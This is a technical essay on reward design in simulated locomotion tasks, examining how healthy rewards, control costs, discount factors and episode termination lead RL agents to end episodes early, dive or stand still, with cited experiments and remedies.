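The default Ant is still hard to trap in this way because it can hardly end an episode by falling and has to leap above 1.0 m instead. If the leap takes five steps at full torque, the Ant loses about 15 points in total, compared with 33 if it thrashes until time runs out. Leaping loses less than thrashing as long as it takes no more than 11 steps. But an Ant that switches its motors off earns 1 per step, or 100 after discounting, so switching them off is the best way to avoid the control cost.

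Exploration noise with standard deviation σ on every motor reduces the reward by an average of 4σ² per step, even if the policy's average command is zero. At σ = 0.5, this penalty cancels the entire healthy reward.

A random policy also earns negative reward on HalfCheetah, −0.2 per step, with no healthy reward to offset the control cost. This can't encourage early endings because HalfCheetah episodes never end early. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen et al., 2016), which introduced the rllab tasks, reports an average return of −90.8 for a random policy on HalfCheetah, the lowest of its seven locomotion tasks.

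The same benchmark gave Ant a healthy reward of only 0.05, but its control-cost weight was 0.005. Gymnasium's Ant has 20 times the healthy reward and 100 times the control-cost weight. Under the 2016 weights, a random Ant lost about 0.013 per step to the control cost, so its net reward stayed positive unless it also hit the ground hard. Its average return was 13.4. The size of the healthy reward is therefore not very informative unless the costs are also known.

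### Escaping costs and diving

An agent that ends its episode to avoid negative rewards behaves differently from one that dives. The diving agent throws itself forward because the burst of speed earns more reward than continuing would, though continuing may well have earned a positive total.

One comparison covers both. Let V be the discounted return that the policy would earn by carrying on, and B the extra reward that it collects by ending the episode. B is negative if ending takes effort. Ending pays if

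B > V

When V, the expected return from continuing the episode, is negative, an agent can do better by ending the episode even if it loses some reward in the process, as with the Ant's leap. If V is positive, ending early is better only when it brings a burst of reward larger than V.

Raising the discount factor makes escape more attractive and diving less attractive. The random Ant loses 3 points of discounted reward by continuing for 1,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, 33 at 0.99 and 211 at 0.999. Diving becomes less attractive because the positive future rewards it gives up count for more. A researcher who sees very short episodes could raise the discount factor and check whether they get shorter, which would suggest escape, or longer, which would suggest diving.

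In Hopper, each extra metre is worth 125 points, so B can be converted into distance. The table shows how much further than usual a dive must carry the body to increase the return. It uses a discount factor of 0.99 and ignores discounting during the dive.

| Hopper's speed and prospects after the dive | Extra distance needed, no healthy reward | Extra distance needed, healthy reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
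| 0.5 m/s, would last 20 more steps | 7 cm | 22 cm |
| 0.5 m/s, would last 100 more steps | 25 cm | 76 cm |
| 2.5 m/s, would never fall | 2.0 m | 2.8 m |

A Hopper that topples stiffly from upright moves its torso about 23 cm forward before it reaches the 11.5° limit. If this takes 0.16 seconds, the torso travels about 15 cm farther than it would by hopping at 0.5 m/s for the same time. That makes diving worthwhile for the clumsiest Hopper only if there is no healthy reward.

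Walker2d has more to gain from diving than Hopper, because the wide angle limit that gives it room to swing its legs also makes its dives longer. Its limits allow a stiff topple to continue to about 50°, which carries the torso about 88 cm forward and earns 110 points. If a push shortens the topple to 0.4 seconds, the dive's discounted return is about 127 points, with 87 from movement and 40 from the healthy reward. Standing still forever earns 100. On these assumptions, the healthy reward would have to be about 1.4 before standing still beat the dive, compared with about 0.3 for Hopper. A Walker2d that can shuffle at 0.3 m/s without falling earns 130, so diving is the better option mainly before the walker has learned to take steps.

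Duan and colleagues described staying at the starting point and slowly diving forward as local optima in the early stage of learning. On Walker, they observed that policies trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, tended to jump forward and fall over. Their Walker had no healthy reward, so a policy that fell lost only the reward for speed it would have earned later.

REINFORCE averaged a return of 507 on that task over all of training, across five seeds. Trust region policy optimization averaged 1,194, and a related method that also limits the size of each policy update averaged 1,383. All three trained on the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain the diving. Duan and colleagues suggest that REINFORCE sometimes changes the policy too much in one update and so settles too early on a poor solution.

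On the paper's Hopper, which did have a healthy reward of 1, REINFORCE reached about 60% of the other two scores, compared with about 40% on Walker. This fits the idea that the healthy reward discourages diving, but the bodies also differ in other ways, and the reward itself inflates Hopper's scores.

Kota, Mishra and colleagues (2017), in *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used the same rewards and also named diving forward as a poor solution that Hopper has to avoid. Their baseline runs with trust region policy optimization had an average return of 911 on Walker (standard deviation 681) and 728 on Hopper (standard deviation 243), so Walker's returns varied much more relative to their average. Some Walker runs may have ended in dives, but the paper doesn't describe the gaits.

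### Testing the size of the bonus

The most direct evidence on the healthy reward comes from Reda and colleagues, who call it a survival bonus. They trained TD3 agents on Bullet's Walker2D with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5, using ten runs for each value. They scored every policy without the bonus so that a larger bonus would not raise the scores by itself.

The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. With no bonus, the policies learned to fall forward, and a basic walking gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced without stepping forward, and policies that set target joint angles instead of torques also tended to stand still, since keeping the targets fixed holds the pose and earns the bonus.

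A short calculation shows why a bonus of 5 could have this effect. Suppose a walker can stand safely and earn h per step, or walk and earn h + v, with a probability p of falling on each step. Setting the discounted return of walking above that of standing gives

p < v × (1 − γ) / (γ × h)

With a forward reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, walking earns more than standing still if the agent falls less than once in 99 steps when the healthy-state bonus is 1 per step, or less than once in 495 steps when the bonus is 5. An agent early in training may achieve the first rate but not the second, so with the larger bonus it never gets the practice that would make walking safe. Without a bonus, standing earns nothing, so walking is better at any fall rate.

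The test covers one body, one algorithm and three widely spaced bonus values, so it doesn't locate the best one or show how wide the workable range is. Bullet's reward also differs from MuJoCo's in penalizing unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. The finding that both extremes fail, in opposite ways, does transfer to MuJoCo.

### The sign of a learned reward

In imitation learning, the designer doesn't set the reward for each step, so its sign depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Three formulas are common:

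| Reward formula | D = 0.1 (clearly the learner) | D = 0.5 (can't tell) | D = 0.9 (looks like the expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.11 | +0.69 | +2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 |

All three rewards rank steps in the same order, and each favours expert-like behaviour when the number of steps is fixed. Their effects differ once the learner can end the episode, because the software assigns zero reward to everything afterwards.

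The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it rewards the learner for surviving even when its behavior is nothing like the expert's. This is why Kostrikov and colleagues could train a Hopper to stay upright with an untrained discriminator.

The reward log D is always negative. Even when the discriminator can't tell the learner from the expert, the learner's expected reward is −0.69 per step, or −69 in total after discounting, so it would do better to fall at once. The discriminator could in principle prevent this by giving the falling step a reward below −69, but that would require a D below about 10⁻³⁰.

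The third formula can be positive or negative, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. It is negative early in training, when the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert and the learner is most likely to fall anyway. Once the learner matches the expert, the reward is zero, so ending the episode doesn't reduce the return.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by using the discriminator to score the absorbing state as well, so the time after an episode ends has a learned reward instead of zero. The absorbing state gets a low reward if the expert never falls, because it looks unlike the expert's data, and a high reward if the expert ends its episodes by finishing a task. The designer therefore doesn't have to know in advance whether ending an episode is good or bad.

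A negative reward is the right choice when the episode ends at the goal. In the mountain-car task that Duan and colleagues include, a car must rock its way out of a valley, and the reward at each step is −1 plus the car's height. The height never exceeds 0.6, so the reward is always negative and the car does best by reaching the target quickly.

### Remedies and what they cost

A constant bonus is the usual remedy, and it works against both escape and diving. Its size has to match the costs, so a change to a cost weight may require a change to the bonus. Gymnasium's Ant would need a healthy reward above 1.33 to cover the cost of uniform random commands and above 4 to cover that of full torque. If the reward were 4 and a fall ended the episode, a walking Ant that gains 1 point per step from speed would have to fall less than once in about 400 steps to beat standing still.

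**Clipping the total reward at zero** needs no such tuning. The environment replaces any negative total with zero, so continuing is never worth less than ending the episode, and the agent gains nothing by ending early. legged_gym, an open-source library from ETH Zurich for training legged robots, offers this as a setting. According to a comment in its configuration file, the purpose is to avoid early termination problems.

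Raising negative rewards to zero removes the difference between a bad step and a much worse one. An Ant taking random actions, which loses 0.33 on a typical step, and an Ant at full torque, which loses 3, both get zero. Training can still reinforce the roughly one in five random steps whose commands are mild enough to produce a positive reward.

Clipping also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a body earns 1 per step before costs and must incur 4 points of control cost over two steps. If it spreads the cost evenly, each step's reward is −1, which is clipped to zero. If it incurs the whole cost in one step, that step's reward is −3, which is also clipped to zero, but the other step keeps its full reward of 1. Clipping therefore favours short, violent bursts of torque, which are bad for a real robot's motors. It also doesn't discourage diving, because a clumsy walker's future reward may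 be zero after clipping, and any burst of forward speed earns more than that.

A terminal penalty leaves ordinary rewards unchanged and subtracts reward when the episode terminates. For the random Ant, the penalty has to exceed 33 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 211 at 0.999 to make ending early worse than continuing.

In the cart-pole swing-up task of Duan and colleagues, the penalty for ending an episode early is barely large enough to remove the incentive to do so. A cart has to swing a hanging pole upright, and the reward is the cosine of the pole's angle, so the learner loses 1 point per step while the pole hangs. The episode ends with a penalty of 100 if the cart leaves its track. At their discount factor of 0.99, letting the pole hang forever also loses 100 points, so leaving the track gains the learner nothing. At 0.999, letting the pole hang for their full 500 steps would lose about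 394 points, and driving off the track immediately would be far better.

Zhao and colleagues encountered the same problem with humanoid robots and advise watching the average episode length. If it falls to almost zero, the agent has become what they call "suicidal", because continuing an episode collects more negative reward than ending it and starting again. The immediate fix is a larger termination penalty, which has the tuning problems described earlier. They offer value-bootstrapped termination as an alternative.

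Physically supporting the robot at the start of training removes part of the reason agents end episodes early, since a body that can't yet stand collects mostly penalties. Zhao and colleagues use a "virtual harness" that applies forces to the robot's base to pull it upright and toward the right height. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk at a commanded height, with five seeds, and faded the harness out over the first 2,000 iterations. With the harness, training got through its early phase of negative reward faster and ended at a higher reward than without it. The method requires choosing the harness's gains and fading schedule, and the policy must eventually walk without support.

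Some of the newest humanoid work still uses a constant survival bonus. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for two Boston Dynamics Atlas robots and the Unitree G1 from about three hours of recorded human movement. They gave the robot a constant reward at every step to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive.

The rest of their reward explains why they need it. For each tracked quantity, such as the torso's velocity or the joint positions, the robot earns

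5 × exp(−e / 10) − e²

times a weight, where e is the error relative to how much that quantity varies in the recording. Perfect tracking earns 5, the reward reaches zero at an error of about 2, and an error of 3 gives −5.3. Errors add up across joints, so on a robot with 25 joints an error of 0.5 in each is enough to make the joint term negative. An untrained policy will usually do worse than that. It also has several ways out, because an episode ends if the robot hits the ground too hard, collides with itself or strays too far from the reference height or orientation.

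The squared-error term has no lower bound, so a constant survival reward can keep the total positive only while the errors stay moderate. Zhang and colleagues also support the torso with an assistive force and torque, which should keep early errors smaller, and they reduce this support as tracking improves. They keep the survival reward when they later fine-tune the policy to follow velocity commands that the recordings hardly cover.

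## What happened when researchers removed or changed the limits

Two groups tested the effect of termination by training Hopper with and without it. Without termination, one group's Hopper never learned to move forward, while the other group's scored about as well as it did with termination.

### Training with termination switched off

Sun and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with TD3 and with their own Context-TD3, running each algorithm with and without termination. In Context-TD3, a small recurrent network condenses the last few steps into a short vector and passes it to the policy and the critic.

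The researchers left the healthy reward out during training because, without termination, it would add the same total to every episode (1,000 points for Hopper and Walker2d, 5,000 for Humanoid) and spoil the comparison between the two conditions. They put it back for evaluation so that readers could compare the scores with those in other papers.

With termination on, both algorithms learned to move forward on all three bodies, and Context-TD3 learned faster. With termination off, neither succeeded on any of them. The paper gives these results only as learning curves, but failure in all six combinations of body and algorithm is unlikely to be due to chance.

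In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared three versions of Hopper, with 30 seeds for each algorithm. The three versions were the standard Gym task, the same task without termination, and the Hopper from the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate collection of MuJoCo tasks. The DeepMind Hopper has an extra torso link and a fourth motor. Its reward is between 0 and 1 per step and drops to 0 when the robot falls over, but the episode continues to 1,000 steps.

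Researchers trained three algorithms on these tasks. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns only from simulator steps. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) also learns to predict the body's next state, and uses those predictions to generate steps for training a SAC policy. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) does something similar with a compressed description of the state.

| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper without termination | DeepMind Hopper |
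|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | similar return | struggles |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | similar return | no reward |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | no reward |

Voelcker and colleagues wanted to know whether termination explains why algorithms do so much worse on the DeepMind Hopper. It evidently doesn't for SAC and ALM, since both did well on the Gym Hopper without termination. Moderate tuning also did not produce good results for MBPO or ALM on the DeepMind version.

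### Why the two Hopper results differ

The healthy reward is the most likely reason. If the environment gives this reward only while the body is healthy, it still encourages an upright posture after termination is removed. The table shows the discounted return of four simple behaviours in each case, using a discount factor of 0.99 and leaving out the control cost and the reward collected during the fall.

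| What the Hopper does | Termination on, healthy reward | Termination on, no healthy reward | Termination off, healthy reward | Termination off, no healthy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls and lies still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls and squirms forward at 0.3 m/s | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Stands still | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hops at 2.5 m/s | 350 | 250 | 350 | 250 |

Sun and colleagues compared the second and fourth columns. In the fourth, squirming along the floor earns more than standing, and a policy early in training can't hop yet, so training reinforces the squirming. A HalfCheetah that settles into running on its back is in a similar situation. In the third column, standing earns 70 points more than squirming, and a policy that learns to stand can build on that to learn to hop.

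Voelcker and colleagues don't say how they treated the healthy reward when they removed termination, so their Hopper may not have been rewarded as in the third column. That depends partly on the version of Gym, so the same experiment run in two versions can test different tasks. Before version 3, the environment also gave the reward to fallen bodies, which adds 100 to every row of the fourth column and leaves the ranking unchanged.

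The algorithms also differ. TD3 chooses one action for each state and adds noise to explore, while SAC adds a reward bonus for varied actions. The bonus might help a Hopper discover how to hop during the short time it spends upright. But MBPO trains its policy with SAC and still did poorly, so SAC isn't enough on its own.

Both groups used Hopper, so a difference in body can't explain their conflicting results. Voelcker and colleagues tested no other body, which limits how far their more encouraging result applies. A Humanoid, with 17 motors and more ways to fall, could well need termination even if Hopper doesn't.

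An experiment that trained one algorithm on all four columns of the table would settle most of this. Neither group ran it.

Reda and colleagues found that a Bullet walker without a healthy reward learned to fall forward, but Sun and colleagues' walkers learned to walk without one. Both groups used TD3. The terminal reward of −1 is unlikely to explain the difference, since a long dive can earn over 100 points. The simulators and the details of the reward also differ, and either could matter.

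### How termination filters the data

Termination also determines which states the learner trains on. In *DeepMimic* (2018), where simulated characters learned to copy motion clips, a character that falls early in training usually can't return to the motion. If the episode continues, most of the data shows a body struggling on the floor, and the neural networks use much of their capacity on states that a good policy would never visit. The researchers compare this to class imbalance, in which one category dominates a classifier's training data.

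An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed, tested the effect of ending an episode if a part such as the torso or head touches the ground. The character normally starts each episode at a random point in the motion clip. The table shows the final scores with and without this termination rule, where 1 is the maximum possible return.

| Motion | With termination | Without termination | Change |
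|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 | −1% |
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 | −52% |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 | −57% |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 | −58% |

The researchers evaluated every policy with termination turned off and from the same starting pose, so the scores come from the same test. Most of the scores come from a single training run, though the researchers say the behaviour was consistent across several runs.

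Without termination, some characters fell over and mimed the motion while lying on the ground. A character on the floor can still earn part of the reward by moving its limbs in time with the clip, because joint orientations and velocities account for 75% of the reward. The positions of the hands, feet and centre of mass account for the rest.

The scores don't reliably show whether a policy learned the motion. In another part of the ablation, which kept termination but started every episode from the same pose, the backflip policy scored 0.730 even though it never learned to flip and only made a small backward hop.

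Walking survived the removal of termination here, although Sun and colleagues could not get any of their bodies to walk or hop without it. Several differences could explain this:

- The imitation reward pays for the right posture at every step, whereas the bodies in the other experiment earned reward only for speed, less the control cost.
- Episodes started throughout the walking cycle, so the character experienced good mid-stride poses before it could reach them itself.
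- The actions were target angles for the joints, which a controller converted to torques, so holding a pose was easier.

The ablation removed the fall penalty and the data filter together, so it doesn't show which one the acrobatic motions needed. Zhao and colleagues tested value-bootstrapped termination on humanoid robots, which comes closer to separating the two because it still ends the episode at a fall but replaces the lost return with a small, steady penalty. However, they compared it with another form of termination, not with training that continued after the fall.

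Sun and colleagues calculate the saving for a simplified problem with a finite number of states and no randomness in how the body moves. They measure learning by regret, the reward that a learner misses out on compared with the best policy while it is still learning. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of states. Termination merges all the unsafe states into one, so the learner has fewer states to explore. If there are N states and U of them are unsafe, then the worst-case regret without termination is at least

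N / (N − U + 1)

times the regret with it. With 1,000 states, of which 900 are fallen postures, the ratio is 1,000 / 101, or about 10. Shorter episodes save further steps, which this formula doesn't count.

The result assumes that a body can never leave the unsafe states once it has entered them. This is reasonable for an untrained Hopper on the floor, but not for a Humanoid that could learn to stand up if termination didn't prevent it. MuJoCo tasks also have infinitely many states, so the formula shows why termination speeds up learning but can't be used to predict how much faster a real Hopper will learn.

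### Learned models and the termination rule

Algorithms such as MBPO must determine whether each step generated by their learned model would have ended the episode. In the usual implementations, they do this by applying a healthy check that the programmer supplies as code. SAC is not given this rule and learns where the limits are only from episodes that cross them.

Applying the termination limit to imagined episodes gives MBPO an advantage on the standard Hopper. When the imagined torso tips past 11.5°, the episode stops, and the critic learns to expect no further reward. The learned model therefore has to be accurate only for an upright Hopper with its foot on the ground or in the air, and never has to predict what happens when the thigh or torso hits the floor.

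Without termination, the model also has to predict what happens after a fall. Velocities change abruptly when several body parts hit the floor, and these changes are hard to learn. If the model wrongly predicts that a fallen Hopper slides forward quickly, the policy trains on that false reward. This fits MBPO's poor results in the Gym task without termination.

MBPO also trains on far fewer simulated steps than SAC, because it updates its networks many more times per step. A run of 100,000 steps without termination contains only 100 starts, and so 100 stretches of data from an upright body.

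However, algorithms with learned models don't always need termination. ALM, which uses a learned model, did about as well without termination. Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, which also uses one, performs strongly on the DeepMind Hopper, where episodes never end early. They left it out of their comparison partly because it would have needed substantial changes to handle tasks with termination. MBPO's difficulty therefore seems to come from how it uses its model, but the experiment doesn't identify which part is responsible.

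### Policies that settle for doing nothing

The miming characters had found a local optimum. Termination can remove such optima because it stops the policy from collecting reward there. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots this effect for a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright.

Hämäläinen and colleagues used a pendulum policy with a single adjustable number, θ. The motor's torque is θ times the pendulum's angle from upright, so one curve can show the result of every policy. They first penalized the pendulum at each step by the squared angle plus the squared torque. Over 200-step episodes, the curve had two low points. The better one was near θ = −0.1, where the motor holds the pendulum up. The other was near θ = 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down, which they compare to a humanoid resting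 on the ground to save effort. A larger weight on the torque makes the two low points more alike, and longer episodes make the false low points more pronounced.

They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (115°) from upright. The effect depended on the sign of the reward.

Researchers tested a reward that is always positive, the sum of exp(−angle²) and exp(−torque²). With its motor off, a pendulum receives 2 per step when upright and still receives about 1 when hanging straight down, because the torque term stays at its maximum. Termination cuts off the reward for hanging, which removes this false optimum.

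In pendulum tests by Hämäläinen and colleagues, termination combined with a plain cost introduced a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over, ending the episode and stopping the costs. Adding an alive bonus to each step removed this optimum. The same incentive favors ending an Ant's episode early when it moves at random, and Hämäläinen and colleagues say that earlier papers had not emphasised the danger enough. They suggest combining termination with rewards that can't be negative, which avoids having to tune a bonus or a penalty. However, the optimizer made slower progress on the pendulum with the exponential form than with the plain cost.

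They also looked at a simulated humanoid with 16 joints in the Unity game engine, whose episodes end if anything but a foot touches the ground. Its policy network has more than two million parameters, so they couldn't plot every policy. Instead they took the best policy from training, picked two random directions in which to change its parameters, and plotted the reward over the resulting plane. With termination, the surface had fewer local optima, both for policies and for fixed sequences of movements that they optimized directly.

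These plots are weaker evidence than a training run. A random plane through millions of dimensions misses most of the optimization landscape, and Hämäläinen and colleagues say that the method can overlook problems, although those it reveals tend to be real. On the pendulum, termination made little difference to their optimizer's performance. They also trained policies on Gym's Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but kept the default termination rules.

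The skill-discovery algorithm DIAYN (short for *Diversity Is All You Need*) trains a set of skills without any task reward, including one for speed. A discriminator predicts from the body's state which skill is running, and each skill receives a higher reward when the prediction is correct. The original paper used the Gym Hopper with termination, and the learned skills included many kinds of movement.

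Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the DeepMind Hopper with 20 skills. In almost every skill they show, the Hopper moved into a different pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held it. Holding a distinct pose makes a skill easy to recognise. The Hopper can hold a pose on the floor for the rest of the episode without penalty, whereas under Gym's rules that pose would end the episode. With only one leg, it can hold few distinct poses upright.

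The researchers conclude that DIAYN's dynamic skills depend on the environment as much as on the algorithm. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of termination, because the DeepMind Hopper also has a different body and they wrote their own version of the algorithm. A run on the Gym Hopper with only termination removed would have been a cleaner test.

### Do the limits change the best gait?

If the limits of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid are loose, as Sun and colleagues believe, termination speeds up learning without changing the best gait.

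In their own experiment, no agent learned to walk or hop without termination, which shows that the search is much harder without it. But a failed search doesn't show what the best gait would have been, so the experiment can't settle whether the limits are loose. To show that a limit is loose, a researcher would need a learner that does well without termination and still stays within the limit.

The Gym Hopper without termination comes closest to testing whether a faster gait exists outside the limits. SAC and ALM could have found one, but their returns stayed about the same. This is consistent with loose limits, but also with a better gait that neither algorithm found. If the environment still gave the healthy reward only inside the limits, a gait outside them would also have had to be faster to earn the same return. A Hopper that moves at 2.8 m/s inside the limits earns 3.8 per step, so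 a gait outside them would have had to reach 3.8 m/s to match it.

The case for loose limits is still fairly good for Hopper, because a body with one leg and three motors has few other ways to move. No comparable experiment exists for Walker2d or Humanoid, so HalfCheetah's cartwheels still raise doubt about Walker2d. Tumbling at such speeds has more to do with the simulator than with walking, and a researcher might want a tight limit that rules it out.

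Whether a limit is loose depends on the task as well as the body. In *DeepMimic*, a rule against touching the ground with the torso is loose for a backflip, because the torso never touches the ground in the reference motion. The same rule would make it impossible for a character to roll or get up off the floor.

Termination can work when the constraint is tight. Sun and colleagues built mazes in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the shortest path is closed off. On an easy maze, Context-TD3 with termination succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, while TD3 succeeded in 2 and two algorithms designed for constrained problems succeeded in 4 and 3. On a hard maze, Context-TD3 succeeded 8 times, and none of the others succeeded more than twice.

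These experiments compare the default limits only with no limits at all, so they don't show whether Hopper would learn as quickly with a lean limit of 20° as with the default 11.5°, or whether a wider range would allow a faster gait.

### The cost: policies that never learn to get up

A policy trained with termination encounters at most one unhealthy state per episode, the last, and never has to choose an action from it. Training therefore doesn't teach it to do anything useful after a fall. If the policy is then run on a body that keeps moving, such as a real robot, its actions after a fall are whatever the neural network produces for states it never encountered in training.

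Termination also narrows the range of healthy states that the agent visits, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In a flat navigation task surrounded by lava, an agent moving at random stayed mostly near its starting point when termination was on, but spread over the map when it could ignore the lava. When the agent always started in the centre of a simple navigation task, Context-TD3 did much better than TD3. Sun and colleagues attribute this to Context-TD3 generalizing better to unfamiliar states.

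Starting from more varied states, which seems the obvious remedy, can sharply reduce returns. In the Bullet experiments of Reda and colleagues, randomizing the initial joint angles cut Hopper's and Walker2d's returns by about three-quarters. Both bodies fall quickly, and if a fall ends the episode, a bad starting pose yields only a few steps of data. The policy can't learn to recover from that pose if it can act for only a tenth of a second.

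A policy trained with termination can still learn to keep its balance. The running policy in *DeepMimic* stayed up after a forward push of 720 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds, enough to change the 45 kg character's speed by about 3.2 m/s. The walking policy withstood 240 newtons, or about 1.1 m/s. Training had included no pushes. The researchers suspect that the robustness came largely from random variation in the actions during training, which would have constantly knocked the character slightly off balance.

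The researchers had to train getting up as a separate skill, with one policy copying a clip of a person getting up from lying face down and another copying a clip that started face up. The face-down policy took 49 million training steps and scored 0.885, and the face-up policy took 66 million and scored 0.838. Walking took about as long, at 61 million steps. The usual rule of ending an episode when the torso first touches the ground can't have applied to the getting-up policies, because their episodes start on the floor.

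They then joined the two get-up policies to six acrobatic ones without any further training. Each policy has its own critic, which predicts how well that policy would do from the present state. At the start of each motion, the system picks a policy at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(V / 0.3)

where V is the critic's prediction, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the critic for getting up predicts 0.5 and the critic for a backflip predicts −0.5, the system is 28 times as likely to choose getting up. When the character fell, it got up with the appropriate policy, and nobody had to write a rule to detect the fall.

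This approach keeps the benefits of termination, since each acrobatic policy can still train without fallen states. But researchers have to anticipate the need for recovery and train for it. Work on humanoid robots still takes this approach in 2026. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained their Booster T1 to stand up in a separate task from walking.

A grace period is a compromise between ending the episode immediately and removing the limit. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) let an Ant spend one second upside down before its episode ended, which gave it 20 steps at Ant's usual step length to right itself. Most of the data still comes from an Ant on its feet, but enough comes from an Ant upside down for the policy to learn a quick recovery, if one exists.

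### Posture rewards in place of limits

A designer who wants an upright gait and recovery from falls can reward posture instead of ending the episode when the agent falls. Gymnasium's healthy reward does this when termination is off. The agent can then earn more reward by getting up, which it can't do if the fall ends the episode.

The earlier example of a HalfCheetah on its back shows how large such a reward must be. In the table, each upright step earns an added posture reward of h.

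| Posture reward h | Stays on its back | Gets up, then stumbles | Gets up, then runs well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 357 |
| 1 | 200 | 131 | 447 |
| 2 | 200 | 221 | 538 |

Once h exceeds about 1.8, getting up raises the return even for a cheetah that can't run yet. The policy no longer has to learn to get up and run at the same time, because each skill now raises the return separately. A healthy limit would also remove the incentive to run on the back, but it would end the episode, so the cheetah would never practise turning over.

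A very large h could discourage a cheetah from running at all, as a large survival bonus did for the Bullet walker.

Termination also keeps fallen states out of the data, which a posture reward can't do. The DeepMind Hopper's reward already depends on posture, since the Hopper earns nothing when it topples, yet SAC struggled with the task and MBPO and ALM earned nothing. The reward is sparse, so a fallen Hopper gets no signal about which movements would help it up. A graded reward, such as one that rises with torso height, would provide that signal. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* gives its Ant a graded height reward but keeps a minimum height as well.
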